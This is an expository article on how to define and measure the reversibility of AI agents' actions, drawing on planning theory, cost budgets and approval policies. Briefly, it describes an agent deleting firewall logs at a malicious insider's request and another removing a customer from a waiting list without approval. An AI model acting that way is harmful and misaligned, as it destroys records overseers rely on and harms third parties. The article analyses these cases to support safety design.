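# True Undo and Costly Recovery: Classifying the Reversibility of AI Agents' Actions

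## What it means to undo an agent's action

An action is reversible to the extent that someone can put things back as they were before it. This now matters in practice for AI agents because they edit files, change databases, book travel and write to customers, and they make mistakes at all of these. Some mistakes take a second to fix, others cost money to repair, and a few are permanent.

### Agents, tools and state

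An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, says there is no consensus on the term, but lists common features such as some independent planning and action over several steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent more simply as an AI system with tools that let it act. A tool is a program the agent can call for a particular job, and a tool call is one request to such a program together with its arguments (which file, what new name, which address).

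A tool call can change a system's state, meaning the facts about it at a given moment. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) divide an agent's state in two. The epistemic state is the agent's context, which holds the conversation so far and the information the agent has gathered. The world state is what the agent's actions have changed outside that context. Rolling back the epistemic state is always possible, since it only requires deleting the later part of a text. Whether the world state can be rolled back depends on what the agent did. If a user rewinds a chat to the point before the agent emailed a customer by mistake, the email disappears from the agent's context, but the customer still has it.

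A side effect is a change that the task did not require. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that breaks a vase on the shortest path from A to B when it could have walked around it. Breaking eggs to make an omelette is also irreversible, but the task requires it, so it is not a side effect. Irreversibility is therefore not in itself a fault. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, has a broader list of side effects that includes ticket purchases, sent emails, deleted files, and even the user's time and money spent on generating text.

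The last term, the principal, is the person, organisation or agent whose authority and means of recovery are being assessed. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) count only the authority the principal already has. If an agent must ask an administrator to restore a file, the file is recoverable for the administrator but not for the agent.

### A world with two states

Much of the formal work on reversibility uses the Markov decision process, a model of choosing actions in sequence when chance affects the results. It has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking a in s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

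In a simple example, the two states are the two possible names of a file, "draft" and "final". The agent can *rename* the file, which swaps one name for the other, or *wait*, which does nothing. Renaming works with probability 0.9; the rest of the time another program has the file open and the name stays the same. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step that begins with the file called "final", and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away is worth 0.9 and a reward two steps away is worth 0.81.

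The best plan from "final" is to wait forever, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The best plan from "draft" is to keep renaming until the rename succeeds. Its value V satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × V), so V is about 8.9.

Whether the agent can go back depends only on the transition probabilities. Here p(draft | final, rename) = 0.9, so the old name will return after a try or two. If the states are instead "unsent" and "sent", and the action is *send* rather than *rename*, the probability of moving from "sent" to "unsent" is zero for every action. Rewards don't affect reversibility, so sending the email can't be undone even if everyone wanted it sent.

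The "Markov" in the name means that the probabilities depend on the present state and action, not on the earlier history. History matters only to the extent that the state records it, and whoever builds the model decides what the state contains. If the state contains only the file's name, renaming the file back restores the original state exactly. If the state also includes the folder's change log, "draft, no renames logged" and "draft, two renames logged" are separate states, and no action leads from the second to the first.

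### Exact undo, compensation and irreversible actions

The state boundary is the stated choice of what counts as part of the state when someone asks whether it has been restored. An exact undo is a further action or plan that returns everything inside the boundary to what it was before, whatever resources that takes. Changing a renamed file back to its original name is a simple example.

Suppose instead that an agent books a hotel room for £200 on the wrong date. When the agent cancels, the traveller gets £170 back and the hotel keeps a £30 fee. The cancellation is compensation, a further action that leads to an acceptable state other than the original one. The £30 is the residue, what remains changed after recovery has finished. Zhai and colleagues trace the idea of compensation to "sagas", a 1987 proposal for handling long database transactions.

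Suppose an agent emails a customer and attaches another customer's invoice. Deleting the message from the "sent" folder changes only the sender's copy. An apology may help, but the customer has read the invoice. If the company cannot accept that outcome, the action is irreversible because the principal can neither undo it exactly nor compensate for it acceptably.

Researchers disagree about whether a sent email is irreversible. Zhai and colleagues treat it as open to compensation, because the agent can send a correction, and *Task-State Governance* (2026), on agents that work through graphical interfaces, gives much the same example. But Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. *CoAgent* (2026), on several agents working on the same systems at once, holds that external mail and payments cannot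 be reversed at all.

This dispute is mostly about what counts as undoing an action, not about email. A "reverse" in *CoAgent* has to restore the state before the call, so a correction could never qualify. Zhai and colleagues require only a state that is acceptable under the user's new instructions. An email with the wrong meeting time passes their test once the correction arrives, but the email with the invoice probably fails it. Under their test, whether a call can be undone depends on its arguments as well as the tool.

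### Four things to settle first

Judging whether an action is reversible therefore requires settling four things first: the state boundary, the principal, the recovery window (the period during which a given way of undoing still works) and the acceptable cost. In a larger version of the file example, an agent tidies a shared folder by renaming 4,000 photographs, replacing descriptive names with numbers. It keeps a list of the old names until its session ends. If the boundary is the names and contents of the files, the principal is the agent, the window is the session, and the acceptable cost is a few minutes of computing, then the renaming is reversible and the undo is exact.

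The company's website looks up its pictures by name, so for an hour its pages had missing pictures. If only the boundary changes, to include what visitors saw, renaming the files back is no longer an exact undo, because it restores the pages but doesn't bring back the visitors who left.

Careful experimenters specify which parts of a system an undo must restore. When Waghmare and Sufi tested undo in Git, a program that records successive versions of files, they compared the latest recorded version, the changes lined up for the next one, the working files and any markers of an unfinished merge. They left out Git's internal history of movements and its timestamps. For SQLite, a small database program, they compared tables and rows and ignored how the bytes were arranged on disk. They also required that no outside party had seen, received or acted on the changed state, a condition that a backup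 can fail even if it meets every other requirement for exact restoration.

Even with the original boundary, whether an action can be undone depends on the principal. If someone withdraws the agent's write access when the task ends, the agent can no longer restore the names, but the folder's owner still can. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing an ABC News report, describes a similar case from August 2026, in which an AI assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it, but the gym's staff may well have been able to put the customer back.

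Whether a principal can undo an action depends as much on the means available to them as on their authority. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text in a plain text box, then reopened them with the browser's restore function. The text came back in the Chromium and Firefox set-ups they tested, but not in Safari. In a richer editor, it was lost in all three. They automated the browsers in different ways, so the browsers themselves may not explain the difference, but the results still show that whether closing a tab can be undone depends on the set-up and the editor.

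This undo is possible only until the session ends and the agent discards its list of old names. *CoAgent* describes a general version in which each tool has three parts: one saves whatever the reversal will need, one makes the change, and one restores the earlier state. The saving has to come first because the change destroys the information. For a tool that deletes a database, the first part copies the database's structure and all its rows. Once the session commits, the system clears the copy, so the database can no longer be restored from it.

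Other people's work can shorten the time in which an action can be safely undone. In Waghmare and Sufi's file trials, restoring a saved copy of a whole file after somebody else had edited it returned the file exactly to its starting state, but erased that person's edit in all eight cases.

Recovery also differs in cost. With the list gone, a person could still open each photograph and type a new description. At half a minute each, 4,000 photographs would take about 33 hours. A museum might pay for that, but the owner of a folder of stock pictures would not. The result would still be compensation, because nobody would choose the same words every time. Exactness and cost are separate, and an exact undo can cost more than compensation.

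### Which actions need approval

The main use of classifying actions by reversibility is to decide what an agent may do alone. IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions, and gives permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments as examples. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from four other countries, recommends classifying agents' actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. It says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when to ask a human.

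OpenAI warns that constantly asking users to confirm trivial actions can train them to confirm whatever appears. Classifying actions by reversibility is less simple than asking about every action, but it lets an agent ask only when a mistake would have lasting effects.

In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, 0.8% appeared irreversible, or about one in 125. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. If the first figure is even roughly right, asking before each irreversible call is a light burden. But the figure is uncertain, because Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls one at a time, and often nobody could tell whether a call reached a real system or a simulation. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where long runs of small file edits raise the total number of calls.

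Classification can also change what the agent does. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the assistant proposes archiving them instead so that the user can get them back. OpenAI prefers steps that the assistant can easily reverse itself to steps that the user would have to reverse, and it suggests making a backup before a necessary irreversible step. A badly designed undo button undermines these precautions by leading users to think they can undo more than they can. The rollback window in *Task-State Governance* therefore marks the effects that the system cannot compensate for automatically.

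A second use is handling changes of mind. Zhai and colleagues let users revise their instructions while an agent was still working, and had the agent roll back only as far as the first costly-to-undo action that conflicted with the new instructions. Over 1,008 runs in simulated tasks, this matched the quality of starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. When the conflicting action was irreversible, no method could fully satisfy the new instructions. This follows from their definitions, but it is useful to know before an agent takes an irreversible action, such as paying a non-refundable deposit.

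### Severity and permission

Reversibility is different from severity, which is how much harm an action does. An agent that switches off a firewall can switch it on again an hour later and restore the settings exactly, but an intruder may have copied the customer database in the meantime. A misspelt greeting in a sent email can't be undone, but it hardly matters.

The firewall change is not reversible if the boundary includes the stolen data. But if the boundary included every consequence, no action would count as reversible and the word would be useless, because every action uses time and electricity. Zhai and colleagues exclude the time and tokens (units of text) an agent has used from its state, because nobody can recover them and they don't affect how far the agent should roll back. It is more workable to draw a boundary narrow enough to test, and to assess separately the harm that falls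 outside it.

Dayos, a business software company whose case IMDA describes, tried to do this for its own IT requests. It scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether human review was feasible. The agent handles the lowest tier, 60% of requests, without an engineer. An engineer must approve its fixes in the next 30%, and it does not handle the remaining 10%. In the published tiers, reversibility falls as severity rises, from "low severity, fully reversible" to "high severity, limited reversibility", so a severe but reversible action does not clearly fit any tier. The lowest tier also includes access requests, though Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access among the actions that are hard to recover from. An administrator can revoke access granted by mistake, but cannot undo the disclosure of anything the wrong person has already read.

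Permissions determine whether an agent may make a call, but not whether a mistaken call can be undone. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance includes an example in which an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, and they are lost unless someone has kept a copy. Undoing an action can also require permission; restoring a file, for example, takes write access. Cutting an agent's access right after a mistake may be sensible, but the organisation should first check who else can carry out the repair.

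## Exact undo by inverse actions and reverse plans

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, have defined exact undo mathematically. They did so mainly because of dead ends, states from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. If a planner can always undo an action, taking that action never leads to a dead end unless the planner was already in one.

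### Actions as lists of facts

Much of this work uses STRIPS, a notation that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. An action o has three lists: the preconditions pre(o), which must all be true before the agent can take the action, the facts add(o) that it makes true, and the facts del(o) that it makes false. Taking o in state s produces the state

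(s \ del(o)) ∪ add(o),

which is s without the deleted facts and with the added ones. All other facts stay as they were.

Renaming a file from "draft" to "final", for example, has the precondition *named draft*. It deletes that fact and adds *named final*. Renaming the file back has the precondition *named final*, deletes it, and adds *named draft*.

*On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* (Koehler and Hoffmann, 2000) defines the inverse of an action as one that adds exactly what the original action deleted, deletes exactly what it added, and requires only facts that are guaranteed to be true after the original action. The paper is mainly about the order in which a planner should pursue its goals, which matters most when reaching one goal too early makes another impossible to reach.

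An inverse action does not always restore the original state exactly. Suppose the action "enable logging" has no preconditions and adds the fact *logging on*, and its inverse, "disable logging", deletes that fact. If logging was already on, enabling it changes nothing, but the inverse then turns it off. Koehler and Hoffmann therefore add two conditions. The facts that the action adds must all be false in the starting state s (s ∩ add(o) = ∅), and the action may delete only facts that its preconditions require (del(o) ⊆ pre(o)). When both hold, the inverse removes only facts that were not in s and restores only facts that were, so the result is exactly s.

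To undo a sequence of actions, the agent runs their inverses in reverse order. Koehler and Hoffmann call a planning problem invertible if, after any sequence of actions from any reachable state, the agent can get back to that state. An invertible problem that has a solution has no dead ends, because the agent can always return to the start and follow the solution.

Koehler and Hoffmann found that most of the benchmark problems of the time were invertible. A robot that moves from room A to room B can move back, and an agent that stacks one block on another can unstack it. One exception was a problem about changing tyres, in which the agent could inflate a wheel but not deflate it. They considered this harmless because inflating a wheel destroyed nothing that a goal or another action needed.

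### From inverse actions to reverse plans

Undoing an action can take several steps. Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, describe a truck on one-way roads. It can drive from A to B but not from B to A, so the drive has no inverse action. If there are roads from B to C and from C to A, the truck can still get back, but it takes two drives to undo one. Those two drives form a reverse plan, a sequence of actions that restores the state before a given action. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, extend the theory with a recovery budget, a limit on the cost of getting back.

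Eiter, Erdem and Faber, in *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring* (2004), defined reverse plans for an agent that notices partway through a task that something has gone wrong. The agent backtracks to the point of failure, then resumes its original plan. In one of their examples, an agent can throw a block, which may land anywhere, or carry it, which always works. Carrying the block back to where it started exactly undoes the throw, wherever the block landed, so an action with an unpredictable result can have a predictable undo. One carry can also reverse a series of throws and carries of the same block, so undoing a sequence may take fewer steps than undoing each action in turn.

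Eiter and colleagues treat this problem more fully in *Undoing the effects of action sequences* (2008). They point out that in ordinary planning the planner normally knows its goal, but an agent that wants to undo something generally doesn't know what state it has to return to. It knows only the current state and which actions it took.

Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, brought the earlier definitions under one general notion. An action a is reversible from a single state s if some plan leads from the state after a back to s. For a set of states S, there are two ways to extend this, counting only the states in which the agent can take a:

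- a is reversible on S if for every s in S there is a plan π such that π(a(s)) = s.
- a is uniformly reversible on S if there is a plan π such that for every s in S, π(a(s)) = s.

Reversibility is universal if S contains every state in which the agent can take the action. An action is universally uniformly reversible when one fixed plan undoes it wherever the agent takes it.

The order of "for every" and "there is" makes a large difference in practice. Suppose an agent can write any text to a file, and it replaces the file's contents with the word "test". This action is universally reversible, because for every possible earlier text there is an action that writes it back. But if the agent never read the file, it can't know which of those actions to take. Uniform reversibility requires a single reverse plan that works for every earlier state, so it is closer to what people usually mean by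 undo.

### How an action destroys information

The file example is one case of a general argument. Med, Chrpa and colleagues (2024), in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, set it out using variables that can take several values, instead of facts that are only true or false. Suppose an action sets a variable v, its precondition doesn't say what v was before, and v has at least two possible values. Then:

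1. There are two states, s₁ and s₂, that differ only in the value of v, and the agent can take the action in both.
2. The action gives v the same new value in both cases, so both lead to the same state s′.
3. A reverse plan that worked for both would have to lead from s′ to s₁ and also to s₂, but a fixed plan of predictable actions leads from s′ to only one state.

So no single plan undoes the action from both states. A longer plan or a more capable agent doesn't help, because nothing in s′ distinguishes the two cases.

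Switching a setting from off to on, with "off" as a precondition, avoids the problem because only one earlier value is possible, so switching it off again always restores that value. Overwriting a file of unknown content is at the other extreme. If the file held 1,000 characters at eight bits each, it could have contained any of 2^8,000 texts, and the overwrite maps all of them to the same result.

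Even changing a simple setting loses information if the agent doesn't check it first. The command "set to on" leaves the setting on whether it was on or off before, so the agent loses one bit of information about the earlier state, as happened with "enable logging". An agent that reads the setting first, and acts only if it is off, makes the same change to the system but can undo it exactly.

Med and colleagues tested actions from 20 benchmark domains. In the average domain, about 39% of actions changed at least one variable that their preconditions did not mention. In the blocks domain, 185 of 190 did, although Koehler and Hoffmann had used blocks as an example of actions that invert each other. The two versions of the domain differ, but the definitions probably explain part of the contrast. Koehler and Hoffmann consider only states that the agent can reach, where a block with another on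 top is never clear. Universal reversibility covers every combination of values, including impossible ones, so an action passes only if its precondition states what a person would take for granted. An action may therefore fail the test because its precondition is incomplete rather than because it destroys anything.

Chrpa and colleagues show how to repair such a description by adding known values to the precondition. In an extended version of the truck example, the truck can drive only to a free place. Driving from A to B frees A and occupies B, and the truck can return through C only if C is free. Adding "A is occupied" and "C is free" to the precondition makes the drive uniformly reversible. A is already occupied because the truck is there, so only C has to be checked before the truck leaves.

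### Luck and guarantees

When actions can have more than one outcome, a fixed sequence may not be enough to undo them. Med and colleagues therefore replace the reverse plan with a policy, which specifies what to do in each state. They call an action weakly reversible if the agent has some chance of getting back to the earlier state, and strongly reversible if it is sure to get back eventually, assuming every possible outcome of a repeated action occurs sooner or later.

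One of their examples is airing a room by opening the door and the window. If the agent shuts the window while the door is still open, the draught may slam the window and break it, and no action in the model can repair it, so this way of undoing the airing is only weak. If the door and window were both closed to begin with, the agent can close the door first, which stops the draught, and then the window. This order guarantees a return to the original state.

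An action can be weakly reversible even if it erases the information about the earlier state. In a bowling alley, for example, a machine stands all the pins back up, regardless of how they were arranged. Rolling a ball could then produce any arrangement, including the earlier one, so the reset is weakly reversible. Few people would call that an undo, and without a record of the earlier arrangement, nobody could tell whether the roll had restored it. Strong reversibility is the useful standard for an agent that has to repair its own mistakes.

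An agent can also lose information it needs while returning to an earlier state. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) considers routes back to two different earlier states that pass through one shared state. An agent that chooses each step from the current state alone cannot know, at the shared state, which of the two it should return to.

### Saving a copy first

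An agent can keep information that an action would erase by saving a copy first, as the tools in *CoAgent* do. The state then has two parts, the file and a backup. Starting with some text c in the file and an empty backup, the agent does the following:

| Step | File | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Start | c | empty |
| Copy the file | c | c |
| Overwrite it | "test" | c |
| Restore from the backup | c | c |
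| Discard the backup | c | empty |

If the original text had been d instead of c, the backup would contain d after the overwrite. Different original texts therefore no longer lead to the same state, and the plan "restore, then discard" works for all of them. The overwrite on its own is still not uniformly reversible, but the sequence "copy, then overwrite" is. Eiter and colleagues allowed for such cases by defining reverse plans for whole sequences, which can have a reverse plan even when one of their actions has none.

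The backup must be empty at the start, because saving a new copy over an older one destroys the older one. It must also hold at least log₂ N bits to distinguish N possible earlier states, which is one bit for a switch and 8,000 bits for a text of 1,000 characters that could have been anything. Finally, the effect of "restore" must depend on what the backup contains. Basic STRIPS actions have fixed effects, so a STRIPS model needs a separate restore action for each possible text, while the more general logic that Eiter and colleagues use can express it as one action.

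The physicist Charles Bennett gave the general form of this method in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973), which shows how to make any computation reversible. The machine records whatever each step would otherwise erase, copies its answer to a blank tape, and then runs backwards, clearing the record as it goes, until only the input and the answer remain. The method needs extra storage because the record grows with the length of the computation until the machine starts to run backwards. Database logs are a similar kind of saved record.

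### How hard it is to find a reverse plan

Deciding whether an action is reversible is as hard as planning. The proof takes any planning problem and adds a special state, a "begin" action that leads from the special state to the problem's starting state, and an "end" action that leads from any goal state to the special state. The only way to undo "begin" is to solve the original problem and then take "end". Any method for deciding whether an action is reversible could therefore also be used to decide whether any planning problem has a solution.

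Morak and colleagues used this kind of argument for predictable actions, and Med, Morak and colleagues extended it to unpredictable ones in 2025. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) then dealt with action schemas, which are general descriptions such as "load package X into truck Y" that become particular actions when specific objects replace X and Y.

| Question | Difficulty |
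|---|---|
| Is a predictable action reversible on a given set of states? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is it universally uniformly reversible? | PSPACE-complete (NP-complete for reverse plans of limited length) |
| Is an unpredictable action weakly reversible? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is it strongly reversible? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Is it strongly reversible by one policy for all states? | at least EXPTIME-hard, at most NEXPTIME |
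| Is an action schema reversible, with a fixed list of objects? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Is it reversible for any objects, under any logical condition? | undecidable |

The memory needed for a PSPACE problem grows moderately with its size, but all known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. EXPTIME problems certainly need exponential time in the worst case. "Undecidable" means no program can answer every instance correctly.

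These are worst cases, and the most useful question is often much easier to answer. Chrpa and colleagues proved that a plan which undoes an action universally and uniformly can involve only variables that appear in the action's precondition. If the plan required a particular value for any other variable, it would fail whenever that variable had a different value, and if it set the variable, it would erase the earlier value. The search can therefore ignore all other variables. For example, a planner needs the map to check whether a truck can return from B to A, but it doesn't need to know where the packages are. On the 20 benchmark domains, the tests of Med and colleagues took less than 0.2 seconds on average and gave a definite answer for about 68% of the actions in the average domain. They found about a third of actions to be universally irreversible.

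The 2026 results on schemas are relevant to agents because a tool resembles an action schema, and a tool call resembles that schema with its arguments filled in. Morak and colleagues prove that a schema is universally uniformly reversible exactly when one filled-in example is, provided that different variables always stand for different objects. For tools that fit this model, a developer could check each tool once instead of checking every call. The condition can fail for calls such as "move the contents of folder X to folder Y", where an agent might give the same folder for both X and Y.

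### Choosing the state boundary

All of these definitions compare whole states, so whether an action counts as reversible depends on what the state includes. If it includes a clock that moves forward with every action, no reverse plan exists, just as the folder's change log ruled one out for renaming. The same is true if the state includes a person's memory of the action and nothing later removes that memory.

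A boundary that is too narrow has the opposite effect. If the state consists only of whether a server is running, an agent could delete every file on it without changing the state, as long as the server stays up. The empty plan, which does nothing, would then count as an exact undo.

Narrowing the boundary can make more actions reversible but never fewer, since a plan that restores a set of variables also restores any subset of them. Chrpa and colleagues use this to speed up their search, because if no plan reverses an action when most variables are ignored, none will when all are included. An action found to be irreversible therefore stays irreversible when the boundary is widened, but one found to be reversible may not stay reversible. Anyone who relies on a claim that an agent's action is reversible needs to know which variables the boundary leaves out.

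Koehler and Hoffmann's remark about the inflated wheel suggests that a variable can stay outside the boundary if no goal and no later action depends on it. For most letters, the time at which someone last changed the file can be left out. That time matters if a program uses it to decide which files to process again, or if a court needs to know when someone altered a contract.

The test also gives a way to handle the passage of time and people's memories. The state can include whether a cancellation deadline has passed rather than the exact time, and whether anyone outside the company has read a confidential document rather than everything people remember. Most actions then remain reversible, but missing the deadline or disclosing the document still counts as a permanent change.

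Koehler and Hoffmann could check a complete list of goals and actions, but an agent working in a company has no such list. In the earlier example of the renamed photographs, the agent had no reason to think that the website depended on the file names. When nobody knows whether something else depends on a variable, it is safer to keep that variable inside the boundary. This will classify some harmless actions as irreversible and lead to some unnecessary requests for approval, but wrongly leaving a variable out can lose data that somebody needed. It also helps to fix the boundary before the agent acts, because afterwards any variable that wasn't restored can be excluded to make the undo look exact.

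Even a well-chosen boundary depends on the assumption, stated by Morak and colleagues (2026), that whatever an action does not affect stays as it was. This is reasonable for a planner working alone, but not for a shared document, where an exact restoration can erase a colleague's later correction, as in the file trials by Waghmare and Sufi. The colleague wants a document with the correction but without the agent's mistaken edit, and the document may never have been in that state.

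## The cost of undoing compared with the cost of doing

A reverse plan shows that an agent can restore the earlier state, but not how much work that will take. It could take a second or a week of an engineer's time. Repairs that leave something changed can vary just as much. To judge how serious a mistaken action is, people need to know how exact the undo is and how much work it takes. It also helps to compare that work with the effort of the original action, since a command that takes an agent a moment can leave its principal with days of work.

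### Exactness and cost

Exact undo can be cheap or costly, and so can compensation:

| | Cheap to undo | Costly to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Rename a file, then change the name back | Delete a large video archive, then spend two days reading an identical copy back from tape |
| Inexact | Create a self-numbering table in SQLite, then delete it, leaving an empty internal table | Email 10,000 customers the wrong price, then honour it for those who ordered and write to the rest |

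In the SQLite example, Waghmare and Sufi created a table with automatically numbered rows and then deleted it. This left an empty internal table that had not existed before. Hardly anyone would mind the leftover table. Restoring the video archive recovers every byte, but someone has to pay for two days of work.

Most published scales combine exactness and cost in a single ranking. Waghmare and Sufi have five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). R1 (restorable) and R2 (compensable) differ in exactness, while R2 and R3 (hard to recover) differ in effort. R2 actions have a bounded recovery cost that is knowable in advance, whereas R3 actions need a human, an outside process or unlimited effort. R1 has no cost limit. Under the suggested policy, an agent may take R1 actions and report them afterwards, but before an R2 action it must ask or have a pre-approved budget. An agent might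 therefore have to ask before creating the SQLite table, yet be free to delete the video archive if it can start the tape restoration itself. A careful classifier could treat the archive's two-day absence as a loss of availability, which belongs in R3, but then an action with a perfect undo would rank as less reversible than one that leaves a residue.

Zhai and colleagues say that an exact undo typically costs little, and they associate unavoidable costs with compensation. Their "reversibility ratio" for a task is the share of available tools whose actions either change nothing or can be undone exactly. If three of an agent's four tools qualify, the ratio is 0.75, even if one of the three is the tool that deletes the archive. They also class an action as irreversible if compensating for it is too expensive, so a rise in price can make an action "irreversible" even though the repair would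 achieve as much as before. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from faults, also uses one scale, with the classes reversible, compensatable and irreversible.

The word "irreversible" is no clearer outside computing. In *Irreversibility*, which discusses the idea's use in medicine, public health and environmental protection, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010) calls it poorly defined and points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time moves on. The philosopher Manson (2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly a value judgement. The same question separates exactness from cost. Whether an undo was exact is a matter of fact once someone has fixed the state boundary, but people can disagree about whether its cost was acceptable, depending on who bears it.

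### Budgets for getting back

Canonaco and colleagues, AI researchers at JPMorgan Chase, add costs to the theory of actions with several possible outcomes. Weak reversal means that some path back exists, and strong reversal means that a policy guarantees return. Neither definition distinguishes a return that costs 1 from one that costs 1,000.

They give every action a positive whole-number cost, so the cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its steps. Let s be a state in which the agent can take the action, and s′ a state that the action might lead to. For a given recovery policy:

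- best-case reversal cost = the maximum, over all s and s′, of the cheapest successful route from s′ back to s
- worst-case reversal cost = the maximum, over all s and s′, of the most expensive route from s′ back to s

"Best case" assumes good luck during the recovery, but because of the maximum, it still covers the outcome of the original action that is hardest to undo.

An action is k-bounded weakly reversible if some recovery policy has a best-case cost of at most k. It is k-bounded strongly reversible if some policy guarantees a return to the earlier state and has a worst-case cost of at most k. If k is 5, strong reversibility means that recovery will never cost more than 5 under that policy, while weak reversibility means only that it can cost 5 or less.

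A policy can also guarantee return without limiting the cost, if a recovery step may fail and send the agent back to an earlier point to try again. Fairness, the assumption that every possible outcome eventually occurs, doesn't limit the number of attempts, and each attempt adds to the cost. Canonaco and colleagues prove that a strong policy has a finite worst-case cost exactly when it contains no such loop. They give the looping case a separate value, above every finite number but distinct from the infinite cost they use when there is no way back.

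### Undoing an online order

The running example is an agent that shops for a user. It searches for a suitable item, adds it to the cart and places an order. Every action costs 1 except returning an item that has already shipped, which costs 10.

If adding the item to the cart works, the agent can remove it at a cost of 1. If the product becomes unavailable first, the agent loses its candidate and has to search again, which also costs 1. Both recoveries always restore the state before the action, so adding an item is 1-bounded strongly reversible.

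Placing the order also costs 1, but undoing it depends on whether the seller has shipped the item:

| After placing the order | Cheapest way back to a full cart | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Not shipped | Cancel, search, add to cart | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Shipped | Return, search, add to cart | 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 |

The best-case reversal cost is 12, because the agent can't rule out that the item has shipped. The worst case has no upper bound, because the last step, adding the item to the cart again, can fail, and each failure means another search and another attempt. The total for a shipped item could be 12, 14, 16 or any higher even number.

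Canonaco and colleagues conclude that the agent can safely add items by itself but may need approval before it places an order. This seems right, but the unlimited cost comes from a strict idea of undoing. A user who regrets an order usually wants it gone and doesn't care whether the item is back in the cart. In the same model, cancelling costs 1, returning costs 10, and both always work. Compensation therefore costs at most 10 (the paper doesn't calculate this, but it follows from the example), while the cost of exact undo has no limit.

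The fairness assumption is also optimistic here, because the seller may have run out of the product for good. Adding it to the cart would then fail every time, and the exact undo that the model guarantees would never happen. The undo is exact only because the state records the stage of the purchase and nothing else, such as the return postage or the opened box.

### Tests on 1,871 actions

Canonaco and colleagues calculated budgets for the 1,871 actions in the 20 benchmark domains that Med and colleagues used. For each action, they looked for one recovery policy that works from every state in which the agent can take that action. To keep the search small, they considered only the variables in the action's precondition. They call a positive result a certificate.

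| Result | Actions |
|---|---|
| Weak certificate | 900 |
| – of these, finite strong budget | 383 |
| – of these, return guaranteed but cost unbounded | 506 |
| – of these, no strong policy in the restricted search | 10 |
| – of these, strong policies found for each outcome but not combined | 1 |
| Irreversible from every state | 158 |
| Unclassified | 813 |

The program finds a separate recovery policy for each outcome of an action and then merges them. Merging is easy for weak reversal, because extra routes can't make the best one worse. For strong reversal, no two policies can give instructions for the same state, because one might lead the agent away from the route that another guarantees. This merge failed for only one action, and a different choice of policies might have worked.

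More actions had an unlimited recovery cost than a limited one, but this is weak evidence about actions in general, because 504 of the 506 actions with an unlimited cost came from a single air travel domain, Zenotravel. Med and colleagues correctly counted those 504 as strongly reversible, but strong reversibility does not limit how many attempts the return will take.

Zenotravel also distorts the average budgets. When every action costs 1, the median weak budget is 5 and the median finite strong budget is 1. The strong median is lower only because it excludes all the unbounded cases. Without Zenotravel, the mean weak budget falls from 4.5 to about 1.1 when recalculated from the published figures for each domain.

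A certificate's finite budget is only an upper limit on the lowest possible cost, because a cheaper route may exist that uses variables outside the precondition. For the same reason, some of the 506 actions might have a policy with no loop. Unclassified actions may also be reversible. But 693 of the 1,871 actions change a variable that their preconditions don't mention, so no single policy can guarantee return from every state. By subtraction, at least 535 of these are among the 813 unclassified actions. They might still be reversible from particular states, or with luck.

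A quicker test calculates a lower bound on the cost of any route back. If that bound exceeds the budget, the agent cannot recover within the budget. With every action costing 1, the test ruled out a budget of 1 for 788 of the 1,178 actions that passed the precondition check, and a budget of 10 for 64 of them. If the test does not rule out a budget, the true cost may still exceed it.

The costs were artificial. Besides giving every action a cost of 1, Canonaco and colleagues tried higher costs for actions that involve more variables, and higher still for actions with more possible outcomes. Every action stayed in the same class, but the mean weak budget rose from 4.5 to 17.2 and then to 19.6. A budget of 10 therefore means little until someone decides what a unit of cost stands for, such as a minute of an engineer's time.

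### Differences and ratios

These budgets measure only the way back, and they are the same whether the original action cost 1 or 1,000. To compare the two directions, let c be the cost of the action and r the recovery cost. Two simple measures are the difference, r − c, and the ratio, r / c. For an order that has shipped, c is 1 and r is at least 12, so the difference is at least 11 and the ratio at least 12. Both measures can mislead, as some invented figures show (the formulas and numbers here are illustrative arithmetic, not published measures):

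| Action | c | r | r − c | r / c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a scratch file that stays in the recycle bin | £0.001 | £1 | about £1 | 1,000 |
| Move an archive to a new supplier | £10,000 | £20,000 | £10,000 | 2 |
| Delete an archive that is also on tape | £0.001 | £10,000 | about £10,000 | 10,000,000 |

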